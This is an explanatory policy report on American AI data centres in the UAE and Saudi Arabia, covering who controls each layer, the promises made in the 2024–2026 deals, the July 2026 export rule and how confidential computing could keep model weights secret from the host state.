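# Hosting frontier AI computing in the Gulf: guarantees, verification and leverage

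## What is being hosted, and who controls each part?

Since 2025, American technology companies have been planning and building large data centres for artificial intelligence (AI) in the Gulf, chiefly in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia. The chips and most of the software come from the United States. The host state, the country where the data centre stands, supplies the land and electricity. To make this arrangement acceptable to one another, the governments and companies have exchanged promises about who operates the machines, who may use them, what anyone may train on them and how the operator protects the models. The reliability of these promises depends first on who controls each part of the data centre, because no party can guarantee how a part will be used if someone else controls it.

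The best-known project is Stargate UAE, in Abu Dhabi. Its partners announced it in May 2025 in *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (2025), on the UAE president's website, mohamedbinzayed.ae. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, builds it, and OpenAI and Oracle, an American cloud company, operate it. Nvidia supplies the chips and Cisco the network equipment. The Japanese investor SoftBank is also a partner. G42 has close ties to the host state, since its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president.

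### What an AI data centre contains

An AI data centre is a warehouse of computers with a power and cooling plant attached. The costly part is the chips, which perform very large numbers of simple multiplications at once. This processing capacity is called compute. Nvidia's GB300 system, the model chosen for Stargate UAE, puts 72 chips in one server that draws about 140 kilowatts, according to a TrendForce estimate reported by Asharq Al-Awsat in *'Stargate UAE' AI Datacenter to Begin Operation in 2026*. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, which pumps and chillers have to carry away. The data centre also has transformers, backup batteries and generators, storage drives, a network that connects the chips to each other, and another that connects the building to the outside world.

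All this equipment produces and runs a file of numbers called the model weights, which determine how an AI model turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge. The weights of a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, may be the most valuable thing in the building. They are also among the easiest to carry off, since a copy fits on ordinary storage drives.

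Training makes or changes a model. Thousands of chips each work through a share of the same data and must exchange results at every step before starting the next, so one slow link delays the whole run. Training therefore needs chips close together, a very fast internal network and steady power for weeks or months, but the distance to users hardly matters. Inference runs a finished model to answer requests. Each request needs one server or a few and does not depend on other requests, so an operator can spread inference over many buildings with little loss. Demand varies with the time of day, and users notice delay.

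The difference between training and inference also matters for security. Inference requires a complete copy of the weights on site. Training also brings in the training data and code, and it produces a new model. The same chips can do both, and the hardware itself does not restrict a site to inference.

The partners advertised Stargate UAE for its fast responses to users. The U.S. Department of Commerce did the same in *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), claiming that nearly half of the world's population lives within 3,200 km. Being closer to users does shorten response times, but only slightly. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so a request from 3,200 km away takes about 16 milliseconds each way. A request from Abu Dhabi to the American east coast takes at least 55 milliseconds each way, while a model can take several seconds to compose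 a long answer. SemiAnalysis, in *AI Arrives in the Middle East*, described the campus as a hub for both training and inference, which fits its size better than the emphasis on nearby users does.

### How large it is, and what is running

Builders measure a data centre's size in units of power, because power limits how many chips it can hold. Press reports often confuse three nested figures for Abu Dhabi. The UAE-US AI Campus is a plan for 5 gigawatts (GW) on about 26 square kilometres. Stargate UAE is a 1 GW cluster within that plan, and its first phase is 200 megawatts (MW). Reuters put the cost of the 1 GW cluster at $30 billion in *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*.

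TrendForce estimates that a GB300 server with 72 chips draws 140 kilowatts, or 1.9 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 200 MW would power about 1,400 servers or 100,000 chips, which is 500 per megawatt. Fewer chips fit if the 200 MW must also cover cooling and other equipment. A more cautious ratio is 350 per megawatt, based on 35,000 chips for 100 MW. The American government approved 35,000 chips for G42 in November 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, but the department published no power figure with that number, so pairing it with 100 MW is an assumption. Using these two ratios, 1 GW would support roughly 350,000 to 500,000 chips, and the full campus 1.75 to 2.5 million. IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE* gives a much higher figure of about one million chips per gigawatt, including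 cooling, which leaves each chip about half the power that TrendForce's estimate implies.

By the same arithmetic, G42's 35,000 chips would use only 70 to 100 MW of the first 200 MW. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 secures Nvidia chips but says needs far more* (2025) reports that G42 had secured the chips it needed for the first phase. So either that phase will open partly empty, or other chips will arrive under other approvals, perhaps Oracle's.

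Chip counts also don't show how much computing power the later buildings would add. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry in the research institute's database of data centres, measures capacity in equivalents of the H100, an older Nvidia chip. It projects 253,000 equivalents for the first 200 MW and about 2 million for the full gigawatt. That is about eight times the compute for five times the power, which implies that the later buildings would use newer chips.

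There is no public evidence that any of this was running as of late November 2026. Epoch's entry, updated on 23 November, lists current capacity as 0 MW and projected capacity as 200 MW in December 2026 and 1 GW in about January 2028. The current figure is somewhat uncertain because Epoch's latest satellite image dates from November 2025, when two buildings were partly finished. The projection is no more certain, because it relies on a comparison with a similar data centre in Ajman, another emirate, which was running more than a year late.

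Official dates have slipped as well. In December 2025 Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who heads the Abu Dhabi state investor Mubadala, promised the first phase for the third quarter of 2026, according to The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025). By June it was expected "before the end of this year", according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026). The UAE's ambassador in Washington confirmed a first delivery of chips to the country in May 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE a ‘great American ally’, says US official* (2026). His embassy's web page, *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, gives 500 MW for 2026, more than double the project partners' figure. The shape of the campus beyond the first phase is also undecided, because Emirati officials began to reconsider it after Iranian missiles and drones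 struck data centres in the Gulf in March.

### The layers of control

Broadly, the UAE has the most control over the parts of Stargate UAE that cannot be moved, and the Americans have the most control over the parts they can decline to send.

The land and power supply are almost wholly Emirati. The site lies near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. At full load the 1 GW cluster would use nearly 9 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. Andrea Zanon, an adviser on economic strategy, writes in The National (October 2026) that this is about three times what all data centres in the UAE used in 2025, and that the whole campus would add a quarter to national consumption. He also describes a 1 GW gas-fired plant that the utilities Taqa and Ewec are building at Al Dhafra specifically for data centres. UAE rules do not yet let companies contract with a generator for their own supply, so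 an American tenant depends on the state's utilities. The tenant also depends on the state to protect substations, cable routes and undersea links, which Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, the government's head of cyber security, lists among its responsibilities in Khaleej Times' *UAE’s AI build-out depends on a united approach* (2026). Whoever controls this infrastructure can switch the site off, but doing so would not reveal the model weights.

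The building belongs to G42's side. G42 pays for the construction, and its subsidiary Khazna develops the site. Khazna's ownership matters because whoever runs a building decides who enters it, and the people who maintain the cooling and wiring work within reach of the servers. In 2021 G42 held 60 percent of Khazna and the state-owned telecoms company e& held 40 percent, according to *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS before the 2025 deals. The shares may have changed since. The study notes that e& continued to work with the Chinese equipment maker Huawei, and it expresses doubt that the UAE's break with Chinese AI suppliers reached far beyond G42.

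Nvidia makes and sells the chips. Epoch regards G42 as the likely owner and OpenAI as the user. The owners on other parts of the campus may well be American, since SemiAnalysis reported an annual quota of 500,000 chips with only a fifth for G42. An owner can in principle resell or move its hardware. The American government limits this through export licences, which permit a controlled item to be shipped to a named recipient and can carry conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls, issues the licences. BIS made G42's approval, and an equal one for the Saudi company Humain, conditional on security and reporting requirements. It has the most leverage before the chips ship. After delivery, its leverage depends on how much the recipient wants the next shipment. Exporters to the UAE have faced looser controls since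 July 2026, as Freifeld (2026) reported in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*.

The operator is the company that runs the machines and decides who gets access, whether or not it owns them. It installs the software, holds the administrators' accounts, assigns the work and keeps the logs. At Stargate UAE the operators are OpenAI and Oracle, though the partners did not say in their announcement how the two divide the job. These American companies operate this cluster, but not necessarily the rest of the campus. G42 has its own cloud business, Core42, and according to Semafor's account of the 35,000 chips, G42 itself sells processing to cloud companies, software developers and users in energy and health care. An operator can do much of its work from another continent, but someone in Abu Dhabi has to replace failed parts.

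OpenAI owns the weights and chooses which models to send. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* promised to make ChatGPT available nationwide but didn't name a model that the company would keep in Abu Dhabi. Withholding its best model is OpenAI's surest protection, although a site without the best models is worth less to everyone involved. Once OpenAI loads the weights, a copy is stored in a building that G42's subsidiary maintains.

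Customers are the last layer, and the hardest to see from outside. Under the May 2025 framework, the UAE and the United States reserved the campus's compute for American hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and approved cloud providers. They also promised stricter know-your-customer checks, in which an operator establishes who a customer is, who owns it and what it will do. The actual users get their computing through the approved providers. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, spoke of connecting every Emirati government agency and commercial institution, and in November 2026 the state oil company ADNOC signed up with OpenAI and G42 (UA.News, *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Some customers only send questions to a model that OpenAI runs. Others may rent chips and run their own programs, which gives them far more freedom. Both kinds have remote access, meaning they use the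 chips over a network without possessing them, so guards at the site would never see them.

### Why the companies went, and what the hosts want

The companies went to the Gulf largely for electricity. In the United States, about 2,300 GW of projects are waiting to connect to the grid, according to Zanon, and a new site can wait years. In the UAE, state-backed bodies plan the power stations, power lines and much of the demand together. Zanon thinks this coordination is harder for rivals to copy than cheap energy. Gulf money also helped. The UAE agreed to invest in Stargate's American data centres, and Gulf funds hold stakes in AI companies.

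The United States had its own purpose in approving the chips. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) places the approvals within a policy of "Compute Diplomacy", and the conditions of access for the UAE included cutting its AI ties with China. The policy has since extended to Qatar. In November 2026 the United States approved 300,000 chips for the country, up to 200,000 of them for American-owned data centres, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026).

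The hosts want an economy that outlasts oil. Emirati strategists told the CSIS group that they aim to get 20 percent of non-oil output from AI by 2031. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, has presented AI services as a possible export, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. The hosts may also be motivated by what they expect AI to become. A foreign official told CSIS that Sheikh Tahnoon expects AI to be able to do any human job in the near future, and a government that believes this will want the machines on its own soil. Al Kuwaiti calls data centres "sovereign assets", which is hard to reconcile with an agreement that reserves the compute for American companies and approved providers. The partners have gone ahead without resolving this tension.

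### Whose trust is at issue

Three parties have to rely on one another. The US government wants to keep chips and models away from adversaries, especially China. The company, here OpenAI with Oracle, wants to keep its model weights secret and its service running. The host state wants the machines on its territory to keep working.

G42 probably doesn't count as a fourth party separate from the state, since its chairman is also the state's security chief. The CSIS paper cites a *Wired* article on years of covert hacking and surveillance by the Emirati government and the state-controlled firm DarkMatter. G42 reportedly absorbed large parts of DarkMatter. A promise from G42 to an American company is therefore largely a promise from the state.

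The promises can fail in these ways:

- Diversion: someone moves chips from the approved place or recipient to one that BIS has not approved.
- Barred customers: a user whom American rules exclude gains remote access, for instance through a front company.
- Stolen weights: an insider or an intruder copies a model out of the building.
- Forbidden training: a customer with legitimate access trains a model that the terms rule out.
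- Seizure: the host state takes over the site or the machines, by decree or by force.
- Attack: a hostile state or group damages the site or the power and cables that serve it.
- Cut-off by the supplier: the US government or an American company withholds the chips, software or models on which the host has come to depend.

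## What have the Gulf deals promised, and what is binding now?

Between April 2024 and November 2025, companies and governments made promises meant to prevent these failures, but published very few of the details. In July 2026 the United States stopped requiring export licences for most of the companies involved. Whether the earlier promises are still binding depends largely on their legal form. A company can enforce a contract against its partner, and BIS can enforce licence conditions, but no court is likely to enforce a joint statement by two governments.

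### The Microsoft–G42 agreement

In April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42 and an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement" on how the two companies would protect and use American technology. Despite its name, no government is a party to the agreement. Microsoft (2024) described it as an agreement between G42 and Microsoft that the companies had developed in close consultation with the US and UAE governments. Microsoft (2025) called it a "binding framework between two private companies".

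Both companies promised to meet or exceed American standards in cybersecurity and physical security, export controls and technology transfer, data protection, responsible AI, and know-your-customer checks. Microsoft says it consulted members of both parties in both houses of Congress during the drafting, adapted the text to their suggestions, and has built a compliance organisation to carry out the agreement. The agreement's clauses do not appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell which standard applies to which building, who carries out the audits, or what happens after a failed audit.

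We can therefore only infer what would follow a breach. Microsoft could enforce the agreement against G42, but it owns part of G42 and earns money from the partnership, so it has a reason to settle a violation quietly. The US government could not ordinarily sue on a contract it hasn't signed, but it could refuse the next export licence, which was probably the threat that mattered. Microsoft was one of the few companies to obtain licences for the UAE under the Biden administration, and it attributes this largely to its work on the security conditions the licences required.

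The agreement probably still binds the two companies. The July 2026 rule changed export regulations, not private contracts, and the UAE Embassy still lists the agreement among the country's commitments on a web page it updated after the rule. However, the agreement's promise to meet American standards changes when those standards change. The export-control part became easier to keep once BIS stopped requiring a licence to send chips to G42. The agreement also gives no rights to OpenAI or Oracle, the operators of Stargate UAE, unless they have signed something similar.

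### The framework of May 2025

The two governments made their promises during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, under a framework they called the US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. The public statement, carried in Zawya's *UAE US framework on advanced technology cooperation*, is only a few sentences long. The United States promised to facilitate cooperation, including the 1 GW data centre, and the two governments agreed to make it easier for Emirati funds to invest in America. Both would protect sensitive technology under "a set of joint commitments", which the statement does not list.

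The Emirati ambassador in Washington gave more detail two weeks later in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (Al Otaiba, 2025). He promised that approved Emirati organisations would keep regulated American technology inside a "Regulated Technology Environment", with extensive physical and cybersecurity protocols, regular audits, third-party validation and active oversight by both governments. He didn't name the auditors or promise that anyone would publish their findings.

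Export Compliance Daily's *New US-UAE AI Partnership Will Ensure Protection of Critical Tech, Commerce Says* (2025) reported that the governments also planned to set up a working group within 30 days to "implement, monitor and assess" progress. The group first met on 26 March 2026, ten months after the deal, according to Middle East AI News' *US affirms 'ironclad' commitments in UAE AI Agreement*, which was written with the help of AI. Afterwards the US State Department reaffirmed the UAE's continued access to American chips "with demonstrable security compliance", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). This is about as close as either government has come to stating the bargain in public, but it doesn't specify what the UAE must demonstrate or to whom.

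No published text sets a penalty for breaking the framework. In practice the United States enforced it by withholding licences, and it seems to have used them to obtain investment as well as security. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) reported that Washington had approved chips for American companies in the UAE, but not for G42, after the UAE agreed to make reciprocal investments. *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), on the commentary site Just Security, said the Commerce Department reportedly authorised sales only after pressing the UAE to fulfil its investment pledges.

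### Licences with secret conditions

A licence condition gives BIS direct power over a company, because breaking it violates American export law. Microsoft says it was the first company to receive licences for the UAE under the Trump administration, in September 2025. It describes the new conditions only as "updated and stringent technology safeguards". The licences allow it to ship GB300 chips equivalent to 60,400 A100s, an older Nvidia chip. The actual number of GB300s is much smaller, since each does the work of several A100s. Under its Biden-era licences, Microsoft had already accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the country. In Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access* (2025), a senior Microsoft executive predicted that other American companies, and possibly G42, would get similar licences.

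The US Commerce Department announced on 19 November 2025 that it had approved Nvidia chip sales to G42 and Humain (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). The announcement came during the Saudi crown prince's first visit to the United States since 2018. Each company's quota of up to 35,000 chips was worth roughly $1 billion, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US authorises export of advanced semiconductors to companies in Saudi, UAE* (2025).

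The U.S. Department of Commerce attached "rigorous security and reporting requirements" to both approvals but did not describe them. It said only that BIS "is engaging with the companies regarding these requirements" and would monitor compliance. The wording suggests that some details were still under discussion on the day of the announcement.

Most public information about the safeguards comes from G42, which has an interest in making them sound strong. In a press release carried by AAP, *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*, the company announced that its Regulated Technology Environment would govern the chips and described this system as "approved under" Commerce and BIS guidelines. The Commerce Department's statement mentions neither the system nor any approval of it.

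G42 says that the system follows the principles of NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that the US government publishes for federal computer systems. It lists controls on physical and network access, screening of staff, continuous monitoring and logging, and the separation of regulated equipment from the rest. Semafor's reporting is more specific:

- The computing equipment is physically separate from the cameras and the cooling system, which makes it harder for an intruder who has broken into the cooling controls to reach the servers.
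- The servers use encryption to FIPS 140-2, an American government standard for cryptographic equipment.
- All the hardware comes from Western countries, to avoid Chinese back doors.
- G42 screens customers, workers and visitors, and it doesn't allow Chinese nationals to work at the data centres.
- Sensors record activity throughout the site. Changes in computing load might reveal that a customer is training a model large enough to raise national security concerns.

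Semafor traces G42's efforts partly to the American CLOUD Act of 2018, which can oblige American technology companies to hand over customer data held abroad. The UAE saw the law as a threat to its control over its own data. So the system grew out of a wish to protect that data from foreign governments, as well as to reassure the United States.

G42 has also offered a tracking system, the Common Operating Picture, that would show American officials where the chips are and who is using them. It announced its "intent" to build this in February 2026 (Middle East AI News, *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*, 2026). In March the State Department said G42 and its partners were "exploring" the idea. A UAE Embassy page now describes a pilot that tracks every workload on the cluster, and quotes Jacob Helberg, the US Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs, calling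 the scheme "a voluntary framework". If that is accurate, G42 could end the pilot without breaking any obligation to the United States.

The licence conditions remain secret. The public doesn't know how often G42 and Humain must report, what their reports must include, or whether American inspectors may enter without notice. It is also unclear what penalties, if any, the companies would face before losing their licences. Just Security writes that the licences for the UAE limited China's remote access to data centres there, but it doesn't give the wording of those limits. They would be among the most important conditions.

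### The July 2026 rule

BIS published its new rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, in the Federal Register on 14 July 2026, and it took effect from 10 July. American export regulations sort countries into groups, which help determine what an exporter may ship without a licence. The UAE had been in groups D:3 and D:4, for countries that raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons and about missiles, respectively. BIS removed it from both and added it to group A:5, which contains Washington's closest export-control partners. One reason BIS gave was the UAE's help during Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran.

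On its own, this move would have removed the licence requirement for AI chips for almost everyone in the UAE. BIS had been enforcing that requirement only for destinations in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 that were not also in A:5 or A:6, and for companies headquartered in China or certain other places, wherever they operated. To avoid lifting the requirement so broadly, BIS kept a special rule for the UAE, under which advanced chips still need a licence unless the final recipient and every end user are on a list of approved entities.

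The UAE government and the American companies on the list may also use License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), which allows many other sensitive goods, including some military items, to be shipped without an individual licence.

| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced AI chips | STA for other goods | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the Ministry of Defense and armed forces | No licence needed | Yes | None |
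| G42 (including G42 Cloud Technology) and Core42 | No licence needed | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI, with their subsidiaries | No licence needed | Yes | None |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi AI investor | Licence needed, but BIS intends to review applications favourably | No | Not applicable |
| Everyone else, including state-owned corporations and government contractors not listed by name | Licence needed | No | Not applicable |

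Commercial recipients in the UAE can import advanced computing hardware without a licence only if BIS has approved them by name. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs makes this point in *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026), objecting to press reports that had described the hardware as simply licence-free for the UAE. The approved companies already include the builder and both operators of Stargate UAE, the largest project. If they are the only end users, new chips for the site can arrive without a licence. The state oil company ADNOC would need a licence to import its own chips.

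The approvals also differ in which subsidiaries they cover. Those for the eight American companies extend to all their subsidiaries, whereas BIS named only two G42 subsidiaries, G42 Cloud Technology and Core42. It didn't name Khazna, the G42 subsidiary that develops the Stargate site. The omission may not matter if Khazna only maintains the building and another company receives and uses the chips, but it leaves some doubt about how far G42's approval extends.

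Other companies can ask BIS to add them. The Secretary of Commerce decides within 30 days, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. BIS says it will weigh national security and foreign policy interests, including whether the applicant can comply with the rules and how well it has complied in the past. The published procedure gives the Defense Department no role in the decision.

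For the most powerful chips, the licence requirement that BIS kept for unlisted recipients still depends on the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 to require licences worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) reports that the administration never formally rescinded it. BIS now relies on the surviving text to control these chips in the UAE, while for less powerful chips it wrote the UAE into the regulation by name. If BIS repealed the Diffusion Rule without adding similar wording for the most powerful chips, it could end up controlling the weaker chips more tightly than the stronger ones.

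The new arrangement also gives BIS fewer chances to examine shipments and attach conditions, because the agency expects about 50 fewer licence applications a year across all types of goods. The STA licence exception requires the parties to meet certification, notification and record-keeping conditions, as the law firm Morgan Lewis explains in *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). Chips for listed recipients need neither a licence nor a licence exception, so those conditions don't apply to them. A listed recipient may therefore face more conditions on thermal cameras imported under STA than on AI chips.

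### The April 2027 deadline

G42 and Core42 are the only recipients on the list whose approval has an end date. Under the regulation, it expires automatically on 6 April 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect, unless BIS gives notice otherwise. Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Skadden, put the deadline at 10 April in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, which is 270 days after the rule's publication. Morgan Lewis writes that the approval expires "270 days after April 6, 2027", which would be January 2028 and seems to be a mistake.

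In the introduction to the rule, BIS said the two companies would have to apply to keep their approval if they had not "become U.S. companies" by that date. It did not define the phrase. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) reports that American export-control experts said they had never seen such language and didn't know whether to take it seriously.

Several law firms read this as giving G42 a choice between becoming American and applying for renewal. But the condition about becoming American appears only in the introduction. The note in the regulation itself ends the approval on 6 April "absent subsequent notice by BIS", with no exception for a company that has changed its nationality. On that wording, G42 would still need BIS to act even if it had become a US company by then. The deadline applies to new deliveries and transfers, and the rule does not require G42 to return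 or switch off the chips it already has.

### What listed companies still may not do

BIS noted in the rule that approval "does not overcome" part 744 of the export regulations, which restricts exports according to who will use an item and for what purpose. Covington explains that a licence is therefore still needed to supply AI chips to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country in group D:5, even if its office is in Dubai. An exporter also needs a licence if it knows, or has reason to know, that the chips will train an AI model for such a company and that the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. American citizens and companies may also need a licence to assist with such training.

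The restriction on training is narrow. It would not cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Abu Dhabi to train a shopping assistant. It would cover a company training a general-purpose model only if the supplier had reason to know of a military-intelligence or weapons use, which a customer with such plans is unlikely to disclose. The separate restriction on supplying chips to Chinese companies may not help much, because a customer with remote access never receives the chips. BIS does not discuss in the rule whether such a customer counts as an end user. If so, every customer of a cloud company in the UAE would have to be on the approved list, which BIS probably didn't intend because it would make an ordinary cloud business almost impossible.

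The rules against diversion are stronger. Moving chips from a listed company to an unlisted one in the UAE, or sending them on to China, generally requires a licence. Morgan Lewis also points to General Prohibition 10, which forbids companies from dealing in a controlled item when they know a violation has happened or is about to happen. Knowledge here includes "an awareness of a high probability", so a supplier can't safely ignore obvious signs that a buyer is a front. The law behind these rules, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows prison sentences of up to 20 years for wilful violations.

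### Did the earlier conditions disappear?

Just Security argues that G42 can now buy chips and host frontier models without the security conditions that the Commerce Department had imposed on earlier shipments. It also argues that the rule removed the limits on Chinese remote access, because those limits existed only in licences that no longer apply. But Morgan Lewis writes that the change is "not a wholesale decontrol", and Covington stresses the restrictions in part 744. These accounts largely address different things, since the law firms explain which general export laws remain, while Just Security is concerned with the conditions that BIS had attached to individual licences.

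Just Security is mostly right about new chips. A company that needs no licence isn't bound by licence conditions, and the BIS rule contains no substitute for them. The rule requires no particular cybersecurity standard, audit or customer check from the listed companies. It also omits the May 2025 promise to reserve the Abu Dhabi campus for American cloud companies and approved providers. The law firms' point is strongest on diversion, which remains illegal, and much weaker on protecting model weights or keeping a Chinese customer from renting chips.

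Microsoft's chips, G42's first batch and any others shipped under the old licences probably still carry the conditions of those licences. BIS did not cancel or mention the conditions in the July rule. The export regulations forbid anyone to break the terms of a licence, and a later change in the licensing requirement doesn't obviously release a company from terms it accepted when it used one. BIS could release the companies from the conditions, and it may already have done so privately.

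Even if these conditions survive, they may cover only a small part of the eventual computing capacity. G42 had received only a "first batch" of its 35,000 chips before the rule, according to Just Security, and it can now import the rest without a licence. A data centre could then hold two sets of identical chips under different legal obligations. G42 might apply the stricter terms to both for convenience, but the rule doesn't require it to.

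G42 also has a practical reason to keep its safeguards in place until April 2027, because BIS will consider its compliance record if it applies for renewal. This incentive is probably stronger than the surviving licence conditions, but it depends on G42 believing that BIS might refuse. It also doesn't apply to the American companies or to the UAE's armed forces, whose approvals have no end date. G42 responded to the rule by saying that it remained committed to "maintaining rigorous safeguards", but did not name any. Morgan Lewis expects the security systems that Emirati companies built for earlier licences to shape what the US government asks of others.

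Just Security overstates how secure G42's new position is. It says companies like G42 can now buy "millions" of chips, but G42's approval lasts only nine months, and few buyers could obtain and install that many in that time. BIS could also remove a company from the list quickly. The law exempts export controls from requirements for public comment and a waiting period, and BIS put the July rule into effect without either.

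### Saudi Arabia still needs licences

The July rule did not benefit Saudi Arabia. As far as is publicly known, Humain's November 2025 approval is still a conditional licence for up to 35,000 chips. BIS can suspend or revoke such a licence, and Humain needs further permission to exceed that limit. The company had announced plans for 600,000 chips over three years, so the approval covers about 6 percent of the planned total. Humain received at least some of the approved chips in December 2025, according to Just Security.

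American companies face the same difference. Amazon or OpenAI can receive advanced chips in Abu Dhabi without a licence, but the approved list doesn't cover their data centres in Saudi Arabia. The Saudi arrangement leaves the US government with more control, since it can set new security conditions each time Humain wants more chips. It also makes planning difficult for Humain, which can hardly commit to a very large data centre without knowing whether it will be allowed to fill it with chips.

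Just Security expects Saudi Arabia and Israel to seek the treatment the UAE received, and Morgan Lewis thinks the July rule will be the template for other Gulf countries. That hasn't clearly happened yet. The approval for Qatar in November 2026 capped the number of chips, so it looks more like Humain's arrangement than G42's.

### What Congress could change

Congress could make the Gulf arrangements stricter by passing a law, which BIS could not reverse with a rule. The UAE's new status has already drawn political criticism. According to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, Sheikh Tahnoon and others agreed four days before the president's second inauguration to invest $500 million in a cryptocurrency company started by the Trump family. Democrats have called the investment a major conflict of interest, while the White House denies any conflict.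 Just Security predicted in July that scrutiny would intensify if control of Congress changed in the November 2026 elections.

The bill most relevant to the Gulf is the Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026. It would allow BIS to require licences for remote access to controlled chips, as it already does for shipping them. BIS could then restrict a Chinese company that rents computing power in Abu Dhabi, even if the data centre's owner is on the approved list. Other proposals would require exported chips to report their location. Any bill that has not passed both houses when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

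## Can model weights stay secret in a building the host controls?

BIS set no security standard in July 2026 for the model weights that American companies send to the UAE. According to Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, the unenforced AI Diffusion Rule would have required extensive security measures from 2026 at certain data centres running export-controlled frontier models in a middle tier of countries, which included the UAE. Without such a requirement, the secrecy of the weights depends on what protections the companies choose to install and who can get near them.

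Encryption protects weights well in storage and on the way to Abu Dhabi. But calculating directly with encrypted numbers is far too slow for a large model, so a chip has to decrypt the weights first, and a readable copy exists in the building whenever the model runs.

### What the host state can reach

The host state has access to the building, its staff and the equipment that comes in. According to Reuters, the UAE's national security adviser controls the builder, G42, so Emirati officials could enter with a warrant or just a maintenance pass.

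Foreign technicians depend on the Emirati state for their visas, and Emirati technicians are subject to its orders. The state could tell a technician to cooperate and forbid them to inform the American operator. Replacement servers, drives and network equipment pass through Emirati customs, where someone could alter them.

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the research organisation RAND listed 38 ways to steal a model, many of which need little or no hacking. They include bribery, extortion, planting a job candidate, an armed break-in and a military takeover. Most of RAND's analysis assumes that a foreign state is trying to copy the weights in secret, but RAND also warns that companies based in countries whose intelligence services use state power on their own soil will have "a significantly harder time". OpenAI is not based in the UAE, but it has the same problem at any site it uses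 there. The UAE's past surveillance through DarkMatter suggests that the warning applies.

### Starting a model under protection

Confidential computing is meant for this situation. It uses hardware to encrypt programs and data in memory, or block access to them, so that the machine's host should not be able to read what it is processing. A company in the United States could use it to start a model in Abu Dhabi as follows.

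First, the company encrypts the weights at home and sends the encrypted file to the site. Anyone who taps the cable or steals a storage drive gets a file that is useless without the key. This works only if the key does not travel with the file and no unencrypted copy exists elsewhere, which is harder to ensure than it sounds. A thief who found such a copy would not need access to the Gulf site. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that AI developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' laptops.

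The server in Abu Dhabi then starts up, and its chip produces an attestation, a statement of the chip's identity and the software it is running. The chip signs this statement with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it. A computer in the United States checks the signature and compares the software with the version the company approved. This stops someone at the site from passing off an ordinary machine as a protected one, or adding a program that saves a copy of the weights.

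Attestation depends on the chip's secret key staying inside the chip, since anyone who extracted it could make another machine pass as genuine. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call protecting this key the main security issue when chips report their own location, and the same weakness would affect any other attestation. The check also identifies the software without showing that it is safe. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, point out that current hardware cannot stop someone from combining individually approved operations in a way that leaks data. (An inspector could use attestations as evidence too, which raises separate problems.)

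If the check succeeds, the company releases the decryption key from a server in the United States. The key travels through an encrypted channel that ends inside the protected hardware, so people at the site can pass it along but can't read it. The UAE could order G42 to hand over everything in the building and still not have the key. The company can also block any start-up by withholding the key.

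It also makes the site depend on a distant server. If the connection fails, a machine that restarts can't get its key, and the company may be tempted to keep a spare key in Abu Dhabi. That would give the host most of what the arrangement was meant to withhold. For its highest security level, RAND rules out any alternative way of retrieving keys. The company also can't take back a key that a running machine has already received, unless it can erase or lock the machine in an emergency.

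Finally, the hardware decrypts the weights and runs the model in protected memory. Users' questions arrive encrypted, and the answers leave encrypted. The server's operating system and its administrators should not be able to read the weights, even if a hacker has taken over an administrator's account.

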